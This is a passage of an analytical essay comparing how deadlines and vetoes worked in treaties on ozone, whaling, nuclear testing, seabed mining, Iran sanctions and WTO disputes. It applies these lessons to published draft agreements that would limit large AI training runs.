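Industrialised countries found it harder to stop using methyl bromide. The parties had agreed to allow exemptions for "critical" uses after 2005. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualifies only if going without the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A country nominates the amount it wants, a committee of technical experts reviews the request, and the meeting of the parties decides how much to allow.

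For 2005, the first year of the ban, governments submitted more than 140 nominations for a total of 18,700 tonnes. The parties granted about 86 percent of that amount, on the grounds that the chemical had no economically viable substitute, according to Down To Earth (2004). The United States received the largest share. An advocacy group complained in PANNA's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that the American exemption for 2005 exceeded the country's total use in 2003. If so, the exemption allowed American consumption to rise above its 2003 level in the first year of the ban.

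The table gives total exemptions for selected years. The figures up to 2024 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's report, and the 2025 figure comes from the Ozone Secretariat.

| Year | Tonnes exempted | Year | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,050 | 2015 | 745 |
| 2006 | about 13,410 | 2016 | 658 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2018 | 244 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2020 | 82.9 |
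| 2010 | 3,572 | 2022 | 43.6 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 2024 | 3.86 |
| 2014 | 484 | 2025 | 2.85 |

Exemptions fell by about 30 percent a year between 2005 and 2012. They rose in 2015 because developing countries had reached their own deadline and could now apply as well. By 2025, only one exemption was left, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada.

This decline happened mostly because governments asked for less each year. The parties seldom refused requests outright. As late as 2008, the United States had received about 90 percent of what it had asked for, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Governments had to justify their requests again for each growing season, and the experts could recommend a smaller amount if they thought an alternative had become available. An exemption therefore gave growers some time but no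 assurance about later years, so they had good reason to try other methods.

Forecasts by the affected industries turned out to be too pessimistic. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective substitutes for all uses in the near term. Six years later, exemptions had fallen by more than 90 percent. AI developers may know more than anyone else about the losses from waiting, but they have the same reason to exaggerate them as the strawberry growers had. B also has a reason to exaggerate the dangers.

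Use has fallen less than exemptions have. Some users drew on stocks from before the ban, and the panel's experts think about 1,000 tonnes may remain in unreported stockpiles. The Protocol also exempts quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, so countries can continue it without applying for a critical-use exemption.

Canada, the last user, kept its exemption for the nursery at slightly over 5 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2022, although the total for all countries fell by about 98 percent over the same period. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). Annual review had not ended the exemption in twenty years. A small exemption does little harm, so other governments have little reason to oppose it. One large AI training run could matter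 far more than thousands of small ones, so Canada's exemption is a poor model for exempting a single developer.

### Exemptions under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. For some of these chemicals, a country can register a *specific exemption* that lets it continue a named use. The exemption expires after five years unless the register gives an earlier date. A country that wants more time must ask the conference of the parties, which can extend the exemption by up to five years.

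The convention also has an unusual rule that once no country holds an exemption for a particular use, none can register a new one. The first exemptions expired on 17 May 2009, and by then this rule barred new exemptions for aldrin, chlordane, dieldrin, heptachlor, hexachlorobenzene and mirex. China had used chlordane and mirex against termites, and banned both on the day its exemptions ended.

Governments can also negotiate for more time when they first list a chemical. The original convention let countries keep electrical equipment containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, until 2025. When the parties listed several flame retardants in 2009, they allowed the recycling of products containing them until as late as 2030. They also listed PFOS, a chemical used in fire-fighting foam and metal plating, with a set of "acceptable purposes" that had no expiry date. In 2019, the parties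 removed most of those purposes or turned them into specific exemptions with the usual time limit. An open-ended exemption can therefore still end, but its opponents must persuade the parties to end it, whereas a five-year exemption expires unless its user persuades them to extend it.

### What made the delays end

The table compares what happens if nobody takes a new decision and who can prolong each delay.

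| Device | If nobody acts | Who can prolong it | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords' delay | The bill fails unless the Commons passes it again | Nobody, if the bill is the same | A second Commons vote |
| EU emergency brake | The draft stays suspended | The objector, by refusing consensus | Nine or more states go ahead |
| Court deferral under Article 16 | The case resumes after 12 months | Nine Council members, with no veto | None needed |
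| Methyl bromide exemption | The ban applies when the exemption ends | The meeting of the parties | Substitutes for the gas |
| Stockholm exemption | The ban applies, usually after five years | The conference of the parties | Substitutes for the chemical |

Whether a delay ended seems to have depended mostly on the rule for renewing it. When a delay ended against the beneficiary's wishes, the beneficiary had usually been unable to extend it alone. The United States needed eight other votes to extend its immunity, and American strawberry growers needed the approval of other countries. The delays also lapsed by default, so their supporters had to organise a new decision each time. In the sample clause at the start of this discussion, by contrast, B could perhaps renew its block just by objecting again.

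The EU brake is the exception, because the objector can prolong the suspension by itself. A way round the suspension reduces what the objector gains by prolonging it. In the earlier calculation, B gained 5 and lost 2 each month from a block that the treaty allowed. If A had a way round the block that cut B's gain to 1, B would lose a net 1 a month by continuing, and would stop even if the block had no end date.

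In an AI agreement, B would not sign unless such a workaround left it some of the protection it wanted. Unrestricted training outside the treaty would not provide that protection. A smaller training run under inspection might partly protect B, since B would know what A was doing, and A could still continue its work.

The balance of power in these cases also differs from that between A and B. The Lords gave in to an elected chamber that could have abolished their powers, and a strawberry nursery cannot defy a treaty with nearly 200 members. The United States could not get the votes to renew its immunity, but it obtained much of the same protection through separate agreements. B would be one of the strongest states in an AI treaty, so after a lapse it is more likely to behave like the United States than like the nursery.

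## Deadlines that passed while states went on blocking

A powerful state can often go on blocking after a deadline meant to settle a dispute. This has happened in disputes over whaling, nuclear testing, seabed mining, Iran, digital tariffs and trade judges. Because the blocking continued in all six cases, they show several ways deadlines fail but not how often they do. The default outcome if states don't agree may suit the blocking state, renewal may need consensus, or missing the deadline may have no consequence. States may also disagree about the deadline's legal effect, or one of them may be blocking to win something else. Most of the six cases combine two or three of these causes.

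| Case | What should have happened | Who kept blocking | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling ban | A review of the zero quotas by 1990 | Opponents of whaling | The default suited them; the review had no set consequence |
| Nuclear test ban | Ratification by 44 listed states, with a conference if it took over three years | Nine of the 44 | The default suited them; the conference could not bind them |
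| Seabed mining | Mining rules by July 2023 | Governments that want stricter rules or a moratorium | Rules needed consensus; the effect of missing the date was disputed |
| Sanctions on Iran | Their return in September 2025 | Russia and China | They dispute the legal effect; later decisions needed their agreement |
| Ban on digital tariffs | Renewal by March 2026 | Brazil and the United States, over its length | Renewal needed consensus; Brazil wanted progress on agriculture |
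| WTO appeal judges | New judges as terms ended | The United States | Appointments needed consensus; vacancies suited it; it wanted reform |

### The whaling review of 1990

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In 1982, its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to cut every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. The ban looked temporary because the IWC was to assess its effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits (full text reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010).

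But under the text, the ban would continue if the members disagreed in 1990. A new catch limit needs three quarters of the votes cast for and against. The ban's supporters had needed that majority to introduce it, and whaling countries then needed the same majority to lift it. Supporters could therefore keep the catch limits at zero with more than a quarter of those votes.

At their 1990 meeting, members of the International Whaling Commission moved the dates in the tables of catch limits forward to the next season (*Amendments to the Schedule*, 1990). They were still doing this in 1998. According to that year's notice, the dates had to change because nobody had modified the ban.

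Meanwhile, the conditions for lifting the ban grew. The Commission accepted its scientists' method for calculating safe catches. In 1992, 16 of the 28 countries present also voted to set up a monitoring scheme. Eleven abstained, and Norway voted against because it wanted the ban to end immediately, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In 1999, members still refused to consider any limit above zero until they had agreed on inspectors and observers, according to the International Whaling Commission (1999). Members never reached that agreement.

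Insisting on inspectors was reasonable, because after the Second World War Soviet fleets secretly killed well over 100,000 more whales than they reported. Without an independent count of the catch, nobody could be sure that fleets were keeping to a safe limit. But some governments, including Australia's, oppose commercial whaling at any level, so no inspection scheme would have satisfied them.

In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the whaling ban was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect. Lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority, or 49 of the 65 votes cast, so 17 countries could have kept it in place. A compromise proposed in 2010, which would have allowed some whaling for ten years, also failed. Catch limits and international trade had proved "particularly difficult" in the preparatory talks (International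 Whaling Commission, 2010). When Japan tried again in 2018, it lost by 41 votes to 27, so the ban would have survived even under a simple-majority rule.

Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban. A member can exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days. Norway never withdrew its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and hunted under scientific research permits instead. It left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

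The block still helped protect whales. Whaling on the old industrial scale has not returned, and several whale populations have grown, although earlier bans on hunting particular species account for part of that growth. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the Commission. If quotas had returned automatically in 1990, the Commission would not yet have had a tested method for setting them.

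### Forty-four states and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can block the treaty indefinitely. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

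The treaty allowed the states that had ratified it to hold a conference on speeding up ratification if it was not in force by September 1999, three years after it opened for signature. The conference decides by consensus and cannot bind a state that has stayed out, so it has mostly urged those states to join. Governments have held these conferences about every two years since.

While the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was being negotiated, India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a set date. It also objected to being on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India blocked consensus at the Conference on Disarmament, where governments had negotiated the text. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

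The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said it was only matching the American position.

The holdouts from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty keep the legal freedom to test nuclear weapons, which India and Pakistan both used in 1998. They also share the blame, since China can point to the United States and Pakistan can point to India, so each does less damage to its reputation than it would by blocking the treaty alone.

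The list is long because Russia, China and Britain reasonably did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But an AI treaty that used a similar list to guard against outside rivals would give each rival a permanent veto.

The treaty has had some effect without entering into force. Its organisation has built most of a worldwide network for detecting explosions, which picked up North Korea's tests. No other country announced a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. Other pressures also discouraged testing, so it is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty.

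### Nauru's two-year rule

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its 36-member Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so a few governments could hold them up indefinitely. Negotiators foresaw this in 1994 and added the two-year rule. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan.

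Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the two-year rule in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The International Seabed Authority had still not adopted mining regulations when the two years ended on 9 July 2023.

Some governments argued that the Council would have to approve a plan, at least provisionally. Others emphasised the word "consider" and argued that the Council could still reject one, since it also has to protect the marine environment. That July, the Council stated that commercial mining should not begin without rules. It set a new target of 2025 for adopting them, and missed that as well.

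In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company applied to the United States under a 1980 American law instead of testing the clause. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that established the Authority, and maintains that it does not need the Authority's permission.

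American officials have since shortened the application process for that route so that companies can move to commercial mining more quickly, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. By July 2026, the United States had begun a licensing process. The Center for Biological Diversity condemned this process in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) as a way round the Authority.

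The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had expected the rules to take several more years. But in March 2026, partly in response to the American push, she said she wanted them finished by the end of the year. An environmental campaigner counted more than 30 open disagreements in the draft. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing, liability and compensation for environmental damage among the unresolved issues. In July, the Council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The full membership then met and also failed to agree, as Keystone-SDA's *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports.

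More than 45 countries now support a moratorium, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about life on the deep seabed to regulate mining there. The argument is strong because the damage may last a very long time. Tracks from a small mining test in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later. The delay has so far kept the Authority from approving any mining.

It has also led the most determined company to go elsewhere. The Authority's legal commission has been investigating whether NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), broke their contracts. The two companies have in turn brought the first contentious cases heard by the Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

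Opponents of mining doubt that finishing the rules would bring the company back. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition told Grist that the Authority should not race against "rogue players". She may be right about this company, which can already apply for a US permit. The two-year rule was more useful in 2021, when the company had no obvious alternative to the Authority.

### How the veto over Iran worked in reverse

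In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore included a snapback, which worked in four steps:

1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day clock.
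2. A Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes. As usual, the resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If no such resolution has passed when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in step three, but none could use a veto to keep them lifted, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing.

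The snapback also had an end date, because the right to restore sanctions would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August, about seven weeks before the deadline. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran's response did not satisfy them.

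The approaching expiry probably made the Europeans act sooner than they otherwise would have. An AI treaty could create the same pressure if B's right to object ended on a fixed date. B might then object to a training run it was unsure about, because it could not object after that date.

On 19 September, a resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted got four votes in the Security Council. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China for a six-month delay also got four. No veto was needed to defeat either proposal. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

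Russia and China refused to accept this. They argued that Britain, France and Germany had lost the right to invoke the snapback by violating the deal themselves. China also blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and later attacked Iran. In their view, the sanctions never returned and Resolution 2231 ended on schedule in October.

A similar argument defeated the United States in 2020, when it tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council, including Britain, France and Germany, replied that the United States was no longer a participant. The argument is weaker against the three European governments, because they had never left. But it rests on the sensible principle that a state that breaks an agreement should not be able to use the agreement's penalties against others.

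### The sanctions committee without a chair

The snapback reversed the veto for only one decision. It also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council still had to appoint people to both, and Russia and China could block those appointments as usual.

In March 2026, they objected even to a Council meeting about the committee. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so the meeting went ahead by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, but it did not produce a chair. By September, members still had not agreed on chairs for any of the Council's subsidiary bodies, and the Iran committee could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Pakistan had suggested separating the Iran committee from the others so that the rest could proceed.

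Russia and China also blocked appointments to the Iran sanctions panel, rejecting eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed in April. On 17 September, the United States asked the Security Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. The resolution got 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. The mandate ran out on 26 September without any experts having been approved, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

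Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. They freeze Iranian assets and ban arms deals, among other things, but no UN experts report on who breaks them. The United States and Britain think Russia and China wanted this, because the experts would have examined Russian and Chinese dealings with Iran. Russia maintains that the resolution had no legal basis.

Western governments may try to replace the panel themselves. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. According to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), one option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that followed Russia's veto of the North Korea panel in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would find that evidence easier to dismiss than a UN panel's.

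An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose state B's block on state A's training run ends automatically after six months, but A may start only when monitored by an inspector whom both states have approved. B could then reject every candidate, which would keep A from training even after the block had ended.

### The tariff ban that lapsed

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, e-books and streamed films. The moratorium was temporary, and members usually renewed it at their ministerial conferences, about every two years. It lapsed after the 1999 Seattle conference, and members restored it in Doha in 2001. In 2024, they extended it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

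Renewing the WTO moratorium on e-commerce duties required consensus. At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States first asked for a permanent ban, while Brazil would accept about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Business Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* (2026) reports that the United States came down to five years. Brazil also rejected a proposal for four. India had long opposed the moratorium but signalled that it might compromise.

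The two main opponents therefore both accepted some extension but disagreed about its length. This resembles Fearon's bargaining problem, in which states hold out longer when more depends on the terms. Unlike a permanent extension, a two-year one would have given Brazil another chance to ask for something in return.

Negotiators were close to a draft after an all-night session, but Brazil blocked the text on the moratorium in protest at the lack of progress on agriculture, diplomats told AFP. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026) quotes Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, as complaining that agriculture had seen less progress than any other sector in the WTO's 30 years. Brazil had a real grievance, but the conference ended without the agriculture deal it wanted in return.

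Developing countries also had reasons to oppose the moratorium itself. They lose customs revenue as films, music and games move from physical goods to downloads. Business Standard puts the potential loss at about $10 billion a year for developing countries as a whole and over $500 million for India. They also want to keep the option of taxing foreign technology companies. Now that the moratorium has ended, each government can decide whether to impose duties, unless another agreement binds it.

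A second moratorium lapsed at the same time. It had stopped members from bringing intellectual property complaints against policies that broke no WTO rule but that, according to the complaining country, had deprived it of an expected benefit. India and other developing countries wanted to keep this protection, and the United States wanted it to end. Members had usually traded one renewal for the other. When they failed to agree in Yaoundé, developing countries lost the protection and the United States lost the tariff ban.

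In a paper quoted by Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave WTO conferences after about two days, before the final decisions. Many of the people with the authority to make concessions have therefore gone home by the deadline, which makes agreement harder.

As a partial substitute, 67 members, about 40 percent of the total, have a separate agreement that permanently bans these duties among themselves. They cannot add it to the WTO's rules without consensus. India and Pakistan have questioned whether WTO staff are allowed to support it, and the United States insists that it is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reports that the General Council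 did not revive the old moratorium at its two-day meeting in early October.

### The appeals court without judges

The United States has used the consensus rule to disable the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. The body normally had seven judges on four-year terms and needed three to hear a case. From 2017, the United States objected to new appointments and reappointments. Judges left as their terms ended, and in December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals (JURIST, *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court*, 2019).

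The WTO's rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise but do not specify what happens if they don't. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the process of filling vacancies begin. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

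The United States complains that the judges exceeded their powers by creating rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also objected when judges finished cases after their terms had ended. Another version of the argument is that governments have less reason to negotiate if they can win new rules in court. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* concedes that governments may sometimes have tried to do this.

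Colombia's group replies that members can discuss reform while the court is working. In the American view, that would mean giving up most of its leverage before getting the reforms. The United States also benefits from the delay, so it is in less of a hurry than the other members to end the dispute. A country that loses a case at the first stage can appeal to a court that cannot hear it, which usually stops the ruling from taking effect. The WTO has counted 25 of these appeals "into the void", according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

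The rest of the system still partly works. In March 2026, the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that members had brought 22 new disputes in two years. They had accepted five rulings without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves. Sixty-one members had also joined an interim arrangement for taking appeals to arbitration, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under it by then, and it does not bind the United States, which has not joined.

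The WTO also has a block that does expire. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine American tariffs on its goods, and the United States objected. A defendant can block a panel this way only once. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the WTO must set up the panel unless every member present agrees not to, and Brazil is unlikely to agree. Under the GATT, a defendant could keep refusing until governments changed the rule in 1989.

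This is close to the time-limited veto in the invented AI treaty. The United States can delay the process briefly, perhaps by a month, but it cannot extend the delay by objecting again or withholding consensus. It can still slow matters down later, most obviously by appealing a loss to an appeals body that is unable to hear the case.

### Which causes better drafting could remove

Some of these blocks depended on wording that the drafters could have changed. Suppose the whaling ban had lapsed in 1990 unless three quarters of the members voted to renew it. In 1982, 25 of the 32 votes cast were in favour, and 24 were enough. If two of those 25 countries had switched sides in 1990 and the other votes had stayed the same, the ban would have ended on time, but whales would have lost its protection. Drafters choosing a default therefore also have to consider whether ending a restriction too early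 would do more harm than keeping it too long.

Clearer text would have helped most in the seabed case. The drafters could have written that the Council "may reject" a plan or that it "must approve" one, and a court could then have enforced either version. But they might not have reached agreement in 1994 if they had had to choose. Vague wording often lets both sides sign, and they then resume the dispute when the deadline arrives.

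Clearer wording would probably have done less to change what Russia and China did about Iran. A clause could have named the countries entitled to trigger the snapback and let a court decide whether they had lost that right. But both governments had strong reasons to protect their relations with Iran, and no one could force them to help enforce the sanctions. In terms of the earlier calculation, the benefits of blocking outweighed the added drawbacks of continuing once its legal basis was in doubt. More careful drafting could still have limited the damage by giving the committee a default chair and letting the experts start work without a vote.

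Leverage is harder to remove, because a state can demand something unrelated in exchange for any decision that needs its consent. Brazil withheld consent on tariffs to press for a deal on farming, and the United States withheld it on appointing judges to press for legal reform. The WTO's rules avoid this problem with panels by making approval nearly automatic at the second request, which leaves the defendant with very little to bargain with. In an AI treaty, B would have less leverage in month seven if A's run could start without a vote and the inspectors were already in place. B could still hold up the treaty's budget, or the next review of its limits, if those decisions needed consensus.

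## What the published drafts of AI agreements say

Several published drafts of AI agreements would give a blocking state this kind of leverage. Researchers wrote them, so no government has yet had to negotiate the wording. Their provisions range from a ban with no end date to a one-month pause. None of the clauses discussed here gives one state a veto that expires, though two thirty-day rules come fairly close.

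### A halt without an end date

The most complete draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. Their agreement has unlimited duration.

They considered a shorter halt, and argue that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race but might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They add that governments would probably also need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment. They therefore prefer an agreement that could last for decades, which world leaders could end early if they came to think a shorter halt was acceptable.

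The halt would be hard to end early because amendments to the draft require a consensus of the executive council. If either the United States or China wanted to end the halt, the other could keep it in force by refusing to change the text. The paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems, but the articles on revision and duration don't include any such conditions. They provide only for a review conference every three years, as in the sample moratorium at the start.

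Before starting a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the code, the data and the expected computation to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes, and the clause sets no deadline, so the United States and China can each block the other's runs indefinitely by telling their inspectors not to sign. A third country would need both signatures for its own runs and could not block those of other countries.

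This veto would cover fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. The same chips would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

The council must also agree by consensus to inspect a suspicious site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft also relies on continued intelligence gathering by both governments and on Article XII, which permits "Protective Actions" against anyone working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes.

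In the earlier calculation, B lost an extra *p* a month if it kept blocking by means outside the treaty after its block ended. Article XII would lower *p*, because it authorises some of those means and discourages the other parties from retaliating. B would need credible evidence that A was violating the agreement, and the council would review what B had done. But if the consensus rule covers these reviews, the council could not find against B without B's agreement.

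The draft does put a time limit on one power. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, chips or research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Suppose A plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the head of the technical body lowers the ceiling to 10²³. B cannot keep the lower ceiling beyond thirty days without A's consent. But B's inspector can still refuse to sign, so the expiry does not help A much. The clause leaves open whether the head may make the same change again on day 31.

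A would still be constrained if it left the agreement. It would have to give twelve months' notice and cite extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it would still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

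Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because if one country leaves, others might follow. They concede that such barriers can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A major power seems even less likely to surrender its chips when it leaves. Such barriers resemble the highest penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model, under which a government complies until the pressure becomes too great and then leaves for good.

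### Thirty days of silence

A related draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It uses the same limits on computation, but a regulator called the ISIA decides on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV* sets out this procedure:

1. A government reports the planned run to the regulator before it starts.
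2. If the regulator does not respond within 30 days, the run has its approval.
3. The regulator can take longer by giving notice that it needs more time, and it can do this as often as it likes.
4. A government that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal to the regulator's director or to the executive council.

The second step protects A from a regulator that is slow or short of staff. The third step removes most of that protection if the regulator wants to delay, because it only has to send a letter. The clause does not fix the length of an extension, but if each letter added another 30 days, twelve letters would delay the run by about a year.

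If any senior official may send the letter, a government with a loyal national in the right post has something close to a veto. If only the director may send it, B has to persuade the director. B could also keep raising technical questions, each of which would give the regulator a respectable reason to ask for more time.

The appeal is a weak check as written. The clause does not define an excessive delay, set a deadline for deciding the appeal, or specify whether A may start training before the decision. The director may also be the person who approved the delay.

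The corresponding clause in the paper by Scher and colleagues replaces the regulator's implied consent with a requirement for two signatures. If nobody has answered by day 31, A may train under the web draft but not under the paper, so the default now favours the state that wants to block training.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter version. If silence counted as approval, a government could submit dozens of plans at once and hope that the regulator would miss one, and a run that nobody had examined could then go ahead. But the draft could have dealt with this by allowing one extension of fixed length, which would have given the regulator time to catch up while still letting A know the last possible day of the delay.

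The two texts have nearly identical exit terms. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also provides for unlimited duration, twelve months' notice of withdrawal and the surrender of chip clusters.

### Five years, then two more

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts from a similar ceiling on computation and asks how an agreement should raise it. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some weaker states do not. He also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

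Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions, which are tests for allowing the ceiling to rise. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties cannot agree on them after five years, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

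This combines a sunset clause with a deferral clause. The limits apply from the first day, but the parties decide later how to relax them. Finke took the idea from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. He thinks AI changes too quickly for that order, so he puts the limits first.

The wording doesn't make clear what happens at the end of year five if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The limits presumably lapse, since Finke says the agreement should end then, but "may agree to … terminate it" could also mean that ending it requires a decision. A party that wants to train can reject every proposal and wait if the limits lapse by default, and a party that wants strict conditions can do so if they continue. One more sentence in the text, stating the default,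 would settle which party has more bargaining power.

Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions so that the new organisation cannot impose tests that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seems unachievable, he suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough. That would help only if the group left out the states most likely to object, which are probably the leading AI powers.

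The two-year extension looks useful in light of the arms agreements. SALT II was signed about 20 months after the SALT I freeze expired, so an extension of this length would have covered the gap. Finke does not say whether the parties could extend a second time.

Finke bases his four months' notice on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a run at the permitted ceiling and begins to build a data centre. The members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-sized centre allowed twelve months, but Finke used the record construction time of about four.

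A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the agreement at about the time the outsider could start training, and it might not learn of the project until later. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, in which case even four months would be too long.

### Why a date is easy to check and often wrong

Finke judges seven kinds of relaxation condition by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the condition is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if some people try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves each state, and *precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

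A fixed time limit is easy to verify because anyone can check the date, but it is a poor measure of safety because it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Lobbyists also know in advance when governments will decide on renewal.

The middle columns of the table give Finke's grades. The last two columns total those grades, counting a low as 1, a medium as 2 and a high as 3. The totals are an illustration added here and are not Finke's. The first total weights the criteria equally. The second weights accuracy by 4, sovereignty by 3, verifiability by 2 and precedent by 1, following the order of importance he proposes.

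| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equal weights | Finke's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 8 | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 9 | 19 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 7 | 17 |
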